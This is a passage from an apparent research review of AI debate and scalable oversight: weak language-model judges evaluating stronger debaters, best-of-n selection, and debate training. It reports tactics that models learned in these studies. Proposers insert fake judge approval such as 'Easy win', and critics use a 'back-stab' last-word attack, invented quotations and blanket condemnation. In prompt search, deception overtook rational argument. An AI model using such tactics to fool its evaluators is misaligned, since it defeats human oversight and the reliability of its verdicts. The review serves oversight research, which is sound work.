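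Later in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a much broader test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, covering nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three "extractive" tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. Five "closed" tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, had no hidden article. One task combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters and chose the most persuasive of four arguments for each side. Four models acted as judges.

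Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The harder test is whether it beats a judge who simply answers the question alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, extractive tasks | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

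The strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was as strong as the debaters, and the weakest, Gemma 7B, was probably too weak to follow them. The DeepMind team therefore considers the two middle judges the best guide to scalable oversight. With those judges, debate had little or no benefit on closed tasks. Even on extractive tasks, giving the judge the article worked better than debate.

Best-of-4 raised the debaters' ratings but didn't significantly improve judge accuracy. The DeepMind team calls this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. The test was weak, however, because four arguments allow only light selection. In the two-sided model with equal spreads, best-of-4 raises accuracy from 64% to 69%, which would be hard to detect with the 384 questions in the extractive tasks. The team also used the debating model to select the most persuasive argument, whereas Khan and colleagues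 used the judge model.

The DeepMind team then rated five debaters against each other in debates with one argument per side. Four used different models without selection, and the fifth was Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. On extractive tasks, judges were somewhat more accurate when debaters had higher ratings, though the trend was weaker than in Khan and colleagues' tournament. On closed tasks, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judges' accuracy varied much. The right answer was easier to defend than the wrong one for every debater, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with persuasiveness.

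A smaller experiment with grade-school math problems from GSM8K also found no positive relationship. Seven models argued for either a correct or an incorrect solution, with one argument per side, before four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and often no better than letting the judge answer alone. The debaters' ratings were also a poor measure of mathematical ability, since two of the judges ranked GPT-4o last. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the smaller Llama 2 judge sided most often with the larger Llama 2 debater. The judges may have been rewarding familiar writing as much as sound reasoning.

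One of the DeepMind team's results favors debate even without an information gap. In one setup, a consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. In the other, a debater did the same while a second debater had to oppose that answer. Judges were much more likely to notice that the chosen answer was wrong in a debate, but they also rejected more right answers, so overall accuracy on closed tasks was about the same. Catching wrong answers may matter more for training, because rewarding them reinforces the model's existing mistakes.

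### What verified quotations do for the judge

Verified quotations may explain why persuasiveness helped on the story questions. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues allowed debaters to use only quotations, only their own words, or both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with the debaters' own words alone. Adding argument to the quotations made the judge less accurate because it gave the debater defending the wrong answer more ways to mislead.

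The more persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations, and both best-of-n and critique-and-refinement increased the number of these quotations. Of 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. So on this task, choosing the most persuasive argument often meant choosing the one with the most evidence. A story usually contains better evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, so a more thorough search by both sides favors the right answer. This matches the economic models in which advocates can hide evidence but can't forge it.

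A reasoning gap removes much of that protection, because a better-chosen argument can do little for a judge who can't tell that it is better. The DeepMind team examined 12 logic debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't recognize that the objection was correct.

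The DeepMind team also doubts that quotation checking is realistic. A person supervising a far more capable AI system won't usually have software that certifies the decisive evidence. Khan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, along with their debaters' honesty training and the fact that missing information was their judges' only disadvantage. They expect useful debates to depend on some kind of verifiable evidence, such as experimental data in physics or simulations in mathematics.

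Nobody has tested the explanation directly by increasing n with and without verified quotations. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the amount of selection and how much the judge already knew. Elasky and colleagues found gains on code and logic, so debate can help despite a reasoning gap. A judge can check an input that breaks a program much as it would check a quotation. Whether debate helps probably depends on whether the judge can verify the decisive point, whichever kind of gap separates it from the debaters.

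### Evolving debate strategies

Another kind of search looks for good debating instructions instead of good individual arguments. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare persuasion and truth as goals, again with QuALITY stories. The search started with 35 instructions in seven styles, including rational argument, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and deception. In each of 20 generations, the instructions competed in debates, the worse half of each style was dropped, and a model wrote variations on the survivors.

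The two versions of the search differed only in how they selected instructions. One kept the instructions that won the most debates. The other scored pairs of instructions by how often the judge chose the right answer, so a correct verdict counted in favor of both debaters.

Searching for persuasion produced much more persuasive instructions. They got higher ratings than instructions from a baseline modeled on best-of-n, which generated the same number of candidates but didn't build on the winners. In one run with a small model, rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. Honest styles may therefore lose an early advantage as a search continues.

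In another run with that model, instructions with higher ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation covers all seven styles, including a control group for which the researchers deliberately kept the worst instructions. Very weak debaters lose and also give the judge little information, so the control group could account for much of the correlation. The run also used only ten test questions.

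Reedi and colleagues mainly claim that searching for persuasion generalizes better, meaning that accuracy falls less on questions not used in the search. Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, gives the full results and reports a significant advantage in eight of twelve comparisons. The table shows accuracy on the search questions minus accuracy on new ones, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest question sets.

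| Questions in each set | Model size (parameters) | After searching for persuasion | After searching for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 billion | −2.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 72 billion | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 7 billion | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 32 billion | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 100 | 72 billion | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The most striking differences come from sets of three questions, where chance has a large effect. A negative figure means accuracy was higher on the new questions, most likely because they happened to be easier. With 100 questions, the differences are small, and one favors truth.

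Instructions picked at random would also show no drop on average, because nobody had fitted them to the search questions, so a small drop doesn't imply high accuracy. The more useful result is accuracy on new questions, where instructions chosen for persuasion frequently matched or beat those chosen for truth, even though the search for persuasion never used the right answers. But in the search for truth, a debater assigned the wrong answer could help its pair by arguing badly, which teaches it little about making a good case. Search with an answer key might do better if it rewarded a single model for solving the problem.

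### A tree of answers, critiques and rebuttals

All of these experiments give the debaters an answer to defend. A model in training would also learn which answers to give, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment measured proposer accuracy instead of judge accuracy. Their main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off, and their main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. They used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step). They picked questions that Sonnet had answered correctly between about 5% and 60% of the time.

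For each question, they built the tree of 50 answers, 50 critiques and up to 20 rebuttals described earlier, then made selections working backward from the last turn to the first. They scored each debate by the probability the judge gave to "yes" relative to "no" when asked whether the answer was correct.

They could change the strength of selection separately for each role. Suppose three critiques of program A leave the judge 90%, 80% and 10% sure that it works, while three critiques of program B leave the judge 60%, 55% and 50% sure. Against an average critique, A scores 60% and B scores 55%, so the proposer submits A. Against the most damaging critique, A scores 10% and B scores 50%, so the proposer submits B. Switching to B improves accuracy if A's most damaging critique found a real bug, but reduces it if that critique only sounded convincing.

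The researchers first removed the critic and selected answers only by the judge's approval. On the grid puzzles, choosing the best of 20 answers instead of using a single answer raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the judge approved more answers but fewer of them were correct, which is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. Kenton and colleagues also found judge hacking when they used reinforcement learning to train a model against the judge alone.

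Adding a critic, without selecting among its critiques, reversed most of the damage. On programming and Lean, the judge approved fewer answers, and more of the selected answers were correct. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and the grid puzzles. Debate also did better on both of these than a lone proposer with an equally long thinking budget, so the gains didn't come only from the extra text.

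Rebuttals mattered more here than in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where they rarely changed the verdict. This may be because Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with a correct answer, whereas Gould and colleagues instructed theirs not to concede. A critic that must attack every answer will make false objections to correct ones, which gives the proposer something useful to rebut.

Lean was an exception. Adding a rebuttal there made the judge approve more answers but lowered proposer accuracy, and extra thinking by the proposer helped more than debate did. The researchers suggest that these problems mainly require a long chain of thought. The judge also couldn't run the proof checker, so it may have had trouble telling a confident defense of a broken proof from a defense of a sound one.

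### What selecting the harshest critique adds

Neither choosing the most damaging of ten critiques nor selecting among rebuttals detectably changed proposer accuracy on average. The same was true with other debaters and judges, with a judge that could reason before answering, and on 30 randomly chosen questions.

Stronger selection did change results on individual questions. It helped on five of the ten programming problems because it found critiques with a working counterexample, as in the random-walk problem. It hurt on another, where the program had to find the cheapest mix of two machines and wrongly assumed that costs always fall to a single low point and then rise. The critic identified this mistake but couldn't produce an input that broke the program, and it admitted that the program handled both of the examples it tried correctly.

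The critic also got the arithmetic wrong in its first example. It gave the costs of using zero, one or two machines of the second type as 9, 7 and 8, which fit the program's assumption. The actual costs are 9, 10 and 8, which violate it. The program still finds the right answer in this small case because it checks all three options, but with the correct figures the judge would have seen that the objection was sound. The model's reasoning mode was off, so it had to work out such examples while writing the critique. The researchers think that visible false starts made the judge suspicious even of critics that eventually found a real flaw.

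The finding that critic selection adds nothing is also uncertain because stronger selection makes the measurements noisier. The best-of-n formula weights the top-ranked answers so heavily that the result effectively depends on about ten of the 50 answers when n is 10, and about five when n is 20. With so few questions, a small benefit or harm from selecting critiques could easily be missed. Gould and colleagues conclude that their results don't settle whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Optimizing the critic might start to help only when a more strongly optimized proposer learns to defeat an ordinary critic.

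A follow-up analysis suggests that the critic helped mainly because the judge's score was averaged over several ordinary critiques, which gave a much more reliable estimate of an answer's quality than a single critique did. Using the same number of critiques to find the harshest one added little beyond averaging, except on programming problems with rebuttals. So even the "unoptimized" critic in these experiments benefited from many samples, and a developer who ran only one critique per answer might see a smaller gain.

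### Equal and unequal search

Most of these experiments measured accuracy only when both debaters could search equally hard. Khan and colleagues paired debaters of different strengths to calculate ratings, but they measured judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same debater. The DeepMind team gave both sides best-of-4 in its main comparison. Reedi and colleagues had debaters with different instructions compete, but both debaters used the same model.

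The ratings suggest how much judge accuracy could change if only one debater used search. Suppose having the right answer gives a debater a 100-point lead, so that the judge is 64% accurate when neither side selects its arguments. If only the debater with the wrong answer used best-of-4 and gained 79 points, as Claude 2.1 did, the lead would shrink to 21 points and accuracy would fall to about 53%. None of these studies reports a direct test of this.

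Gould and colleagues gave one side more search by selecting heavily among the proposer's answers while leaving the critic unoptimized. Proposer accuracy generally rose. A proposer that searches over its own answers can win by finding a correct one, and it will tend to do so as long as correct answers survive criticism better than wrong ones. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment had to defend an assigned answer, so search could improve only their case for it. The accuracy gain does not necessarily contradict the economic models, in which the risk from unequal advocates applies to those who must defend a given side, as lawyers do.

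## Experiments that train debaters to win

Several teams have gone beyond best-of-n and trained debaters to win. Early studies, in which debaters could quote from a story the judge couldn't see, found that the training helped the judge or made little difference. In two 2026 studies on mathematics problems that the judge could read in full, training made proposers more accurate, but critics also learned to exploit the judge.

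### How training adds pressure

In a typical reinforcement learning step, the model attempts the same question several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. The program then updates the model to make the above-average attempts slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each of 64 questions at every step, so 100 steps used about 51,000 debates.

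Over many training steps, rare tactics can become common, especially those that win on many different questions, because almost every batch rewards them. Kenton and colleagues found signs that tactics for persuading an AI judge work across questions in this way. When they rewarded a model for matching the true answers, it earned much more reward on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from an AI judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap considerably when the reward was based on true answers, but only a little when it came from the judge.

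The researchers are still investigating why, but they suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar on every question, while the mathematical skills needed vary from problem to problem. If so, a model trained on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could learn to fool it on all the others.

### Debaters trained on hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension benchmark that Khan and colleagues later used. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the judge's score for the opposing answer.

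Training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-n made them even more so, but neither had a strong effect on judge accuracy. Radhakrishnan trained the judge in parallel on questions with known answers, which raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 steps, measured across the same set of debaters. A second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned something about weighing arguments.

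Radhakrishnan also found that a difference in strength between the two debaters seriously affected judge accuracy. Part of this effect comes from the ratings themselves, since a higher-rated debater wins more often by definition. But the judge with the most training was notably less affected, so training judges may give some protection when debaters are unequal.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training debaters to win can itself make a judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They used the same kind of story questions, with Llama 3 8B as the debater. They trained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

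Their method, a variant of direct preference optimization, learns from pairs of speeches. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each one and recorded how confident the judge ended up in that side. If one speech led to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, their settings trained the model to prefer the first with probability

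1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.7 − 0.5))) = 80%.

A second setting limited how far the model could move from its starting point. With both settings, training in this example aims to multiply the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's by about 16.

The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points. After similar training, consultants' success rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but judge accuracy didn't improve.

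Training affected debaters and consultants differently. Debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Consultants quoted less than before, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. The researchers also had GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, judge both groups. It ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but the two judges agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). Arnesen and colleagues take this as a sign that the consultants had learned to appeal to one particular judge. However, both judges were GPT-4 models, so the debaters could still have been exploiting a weakness that the two shared.

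Rebuttal contributed little to the judges' accuracy. Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's speeches. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as informative as two-round debates. The benefit of training seems to have come mainly from better use of quotations, as it did when Khan and colleagues used best-of-n.

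### Better answers and worse verdicts

The debaters in these experiments had to defend an assigned answer. Wells and colleagues instead trained a proposer to solve competition mathematics problems and a critic to attack its solutions, with no hidden text. Qwen3-30B played both roles, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the short debates, the critic replied once. In the long debates, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic replied again.

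Proposer accuracy on new problems rose during training in both versions. The proposer ended up less accurate than a model trained on the true answers but more accurate than one that the judge rewarded without hearing a critic. But in the long version, the verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

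The transcripts show that the critic managed this by learning to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it contained a mistake. For example, it called solutions incomplete or insufficient as a proof. In the long version, the critic also learned to exploit having the last word. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then declared the solution wrong in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this the back-stab strategy.

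The proposer could keep improving because its updates depend on how its attempts at a problem compare with one another. Suppose that a fraction p of its attempts are correct, and that the judge accepts a share a of correct solutions and a share b of wrong ones. The average reward is then pa + (1 − p)b. A correct attempt beats that average by

a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b),

and a wrong attempt falls short of it by p(a − b). If the critic lowers a and b by the same amount, the proposer's incentive doesn't change at all.

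In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, a harsh critic cut judge accuracy from 80% to 59%, but a − b fell only from 58 to 45 points. The incentive disappears only if a − b reaches zero, which would happen if the judge rejected everything.

The accuracy results are preliminary. Wells and colleagues reported one random seed, put more work into the prompts for debate than into the prompts for the version without a critic, and didn't test a critic that stayed fixed during training. They think the judge hacking may be the more important observation. They saw it with both judges, and it follows from rules under which the critic always gains from a rejection and always speaks last.

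They suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would make debate robust or whether critics would find subtler tactics.

### Training with a critic at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues published a larger study in August 2026. They trained a debater of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

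In the baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution and rewarded it without a critic's reply. In the main form of debate, a critic replied once, and in a longer form the proposer then answered the critic. To estimate the best result they could expect, the researchers also trained a model on the true answers, which they otherwise used only for measurement.

One model learned both debate roles. For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random, such as the critique. It generated everything before that turn once, then generated several versions of the turn and continued each to a verdict. Only the chosen turn affected the update. About half of the training in the main debate therefore went into critiques, which developers would discard at deployment. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter its normal value to keep the two-player training stable.

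Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the penalty for going over grew with the excess. The proposer's solution and the debaters' hidden reasoning had no word limit.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% after training with debate, 72.6% after training with a judge but no critic, and 77.3% after training on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training on the true answers. That percentage is uncertain because the 77.3% comes from a single run. If the true value were 75.9%, the bottom of the reported interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that accuracy peaked higher with debate than without a critic, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same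 problem as independent.

Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because developers who need a judge don't know the right answers and so can't stop training at the peak. Accuracy declined without a critic, even as the judge's approval kept rising, but stayed close to its peak with one.

The critic also kept the verdicts informative for longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which can be written as

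(a − b) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))],

where q is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. The coefficient contains a − b, the same difference that gives the proposer its incentive to be right. In the example with the harsh critic, it falls from 0.58 to 0.37.

### What the debaters learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add remarks to its solutions that approved of its reasoning, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge checked less of the work, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

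In one of the published transcripts, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible orders for the remaining typing. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, and counting these cases gives 704. After its wrong answer, the proposer wrote that the critic had found no flaws and the judge had praised the logic. It added "Easy win," and the judge accepted the solution.

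With a critic in the game, the proposer stopped making these remarks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Some critiques were as useful as Irving and colleagues had hoped. In one debate, the proposer found that the minimum of an expression was about 15.86 by assuming that a sum could fall to about 3.62. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that this was impossible, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The correct minimum is about 15.97, so the proposer's answer was less than 1% off and would have looked plausible.

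The critic also learned to object to ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These objections sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but seldom did by the end. Kenton and colleagues write in a blog post that they had hoped the critic would argue like a highly motivated lawyer. The critic did point out specific mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against the "catastrophic" solution.

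### Word limits and the advantage of replying

The good results depended on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, critiques became much longer because the judge tended to favor long arguments. The critic soon won on almost every problem, and proposer accuracy collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly every solution, a − b is close to zero, and a correct solution earns hardly more than a wrong one.

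Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. This seriously qualifies their main result, because although the critic stopped the proposer from exploiting the judge, the critic then had to be kept from doing the same.

They think the critic has an advantage because it can fit its objection to a finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any objection. Some of this advantage is useful, since it pushes the proposer to write solutions that are correct and easy to check. But the judge then has to be able to tell a good objection from a bad one.

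A word limit restricts honest critics too. The critic in the minimum problem needed only a few sentences, but a subtle error in a long proof may take pages to explain. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, so the shorter limits apparently did little harm on these problems. At 150 words, however, the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. If a task's errors take 1,000 words to explain, developers would have to choose between a limit too short to explain them and one long enough that the critic could overwhelm the judge.

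Developers could avoid the problem by not training the critic. Gould and colleagues found that optimizing the critic with best-of-n added little, which suggested that an unoptimized critic might be enough. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. The two findings may be compatible, because a proposer has many chances to learn what a fixed critic overlooks during training, but none under best-of-n.

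Restrictions on the proposer alone didn't help either. The model learned to hack the judge even faster when the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem. When the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Weaker judges and a chance to answer

To find out whether debate helps a weaker judge more, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its explanation to fewer than fifty words. This weakened judge could solve few problems on its own. Without a critic, the proposer learned to hack it sooner. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, apparently because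 one critique was enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

Weakening the judge made the debaters behave worse. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. When the proposer was given the final turn, it responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates. One reason may be that an invented quotation is easy to check once the proposer points it out.

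In Wells and colleagues' long version, a rebuttal gave no such protection, because the critic spoke again afterward and could save its attack for the end. A rebuttal may therefore help only when it comes after the critic's last statement.

### When rewards override instructions

The critic's instructions had little effect in the long run. One prompt told it to be an "honest broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. Another told it to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Critics with either prompt ended up making the same adversarial, nitpicking arguments, because both earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

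Training also overrode instructions to deceive. The researchers told a proposer to hide a mistake in its work and give a wrong final answer. It obeyed at first, sometimes clumsily, writing in one solution, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." It then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a normal proposer. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win.

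In some runs with the weakened judge, the critic was told to mislead as well. This critic was still inventing errors at the end of training, and the judge's verdicts were worse, but the proposer improved about as much as it did against a normal critic.

They call this a relatively mild test. A model instructed to deceive may stop deceiving more easily than one that learned to deceive during earlier training.

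Developers could instead reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. This kind of training requires knowing the right answers, so developers couldn't use it on the questions where they most need debate. Kenton and colleagues tried it anyway to see what the critic was capable of. They froze the proposer and trained two critics. They rewarded the first for judging the solutions correctly itself, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. They rewarded the second when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly.

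The model could evidently learn to recognize mistakes but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict. They think persuading this judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than attacking the solution or exploiting the judge's blind spots. If that holds more generally, a critic trained only to win will tend to learn the less honest skills first.

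### Why the two studies reached different results

Kenton and colleagues report that debate reduced judge hacking, while Wells and colleagues report that judge hacking got worse. Their experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems | Similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
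| Debater at the start | Already solved most of the problems | Slightly below the judge's 66% |
| Hidden reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No limit |
| Length of critiques | Up to 768 tokens | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or the proposer in the longer version |
| Random seeds or runs with debate | One seed | Four runs |
| Proposer accuracy | Rose during training | Rose, then held steady |
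| Judge's verdicts | Rejected more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues argue that Wells and colleagues weakened their debater by restricting its reasoning because it had nearly mastered its problems before training. If so, accuracy may have risen partly because the model learned to fit its solutions into 768 tokens rather than because it learned new mathematics.

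Easy problems may also encourage bad criticism. When most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections gets most of its chances to earn reward from attacking correct work. Harder problems lead to more real errors, so looking for them earns more reward.

The limits on critiques probably matter most, because when Kenton and colleagues removed them, their critic also dominated the debate. But their proposer's accuracy collapsed, whereas in Wells and colleagues' runs it kept rising, perhaps because the judge still accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones when training ended. Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 steps of training cost only about $250, and a much longer run might have ended in collapse too.

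Unlike those two teams, Guan and Hou (2026) used a protocol with theoretical guarantees, prover–estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, they tried to train Llama-3.2-1B in both roles on QuALITY stories. Larger models checked the final claims. The estimator learned to match those checks, and the prover was rewarded for exposing claims the estimator had misjudged. Training led to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave no useful information.

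Guan and Hou argue that a protocol can have a good equilibrium that gradual training never reaches. That is a concern for any proof about perfect play, but results from a model this small are weak evidence for it. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The theorem also relies on an estimator with more computation than the prover, but in this experiment the two were the same size.

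### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Their weakened judge was easier to hack, but this could be because it was a worse judge in absolute terms or because it was further behind the debater. Wang tried to separate these two explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026).

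The experiment involved no debate. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems in 12 pairings with eight judges. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts without reasoning first. To measure how deeply a model had fooled its judge, Wang used

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepted later. If the share rises from 20% to 60%, the model has achieved half of the possible damage. The table shows the results for the smaller model. The second column gives the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

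| Judge (billions of parameters) | Chance of ranking answers correctly | Steps until 30% of possible damage | Damage at steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 74% | 14 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 84% | 17 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 89% | 49 | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 76% | 19 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 84% | 23 | 67% |
| OLMo 2 (1) | 76% | 13 | 99% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 83% | 17 | 85% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were damaged less. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between this initial ability and damage was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The judge's lead over the model it was judging correlated more weakly with damage (−0.30), and the confidence interval included zero.

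Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance also contradict the idea that this lead determines how quickly the damage occurs. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. On that idea, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to reach 50% of the possible damage, but it did so 3.5 times sooner.

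With only 12 pairings, Wang can't formally rule out either explanation. Seven of the eight judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges weaker than the models they oversee. Results from the one smaller judge didn't suggest that the size gap mattered, but that judge came from a different model family and solved the problems about as well as the model it judged.

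The judges' approval rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With the smallest OLMo judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while approval reached 100%. Training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but did not clearly improve the smaller model's, so the judges can't be the only reason the smaller model failed to improve. The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the model correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

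If the same pattern holds for debate, developers could estimate part of the risk by testing how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones before training. The judge's size would be a poor substitute, since the damage ranged from 37% to 85% of what was possible among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers would also have to repeat the test during training, because the judge's performance can change as the critic learns new tactics.

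## How persuasive AI affects people who hear only one side

Researchers who trained debaters to win used AI judges, as did most of those who used best-of-n. Most of the evidence on how optimized arguments affect people comes from persuasion research, in which one AI tries to change one person's mind in conversation, a setup close to consultancy.

### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to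 politics.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had a week to prepare and had typically already held about 10,000 conversations. They moved opinions 6.9 points further than the control conversations did, and AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

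In the second experiment, the debaters got a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI whose messages they had shortened and delayed to match the debaters'.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
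| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached champion debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

When restricted to human speed and length, the AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the restrictions changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

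Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasive effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or listeners may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The second would work like best-of-n, with the listener selecting the argument. The third would be a weakness that a debater could exploit equally well when defending a false answer.

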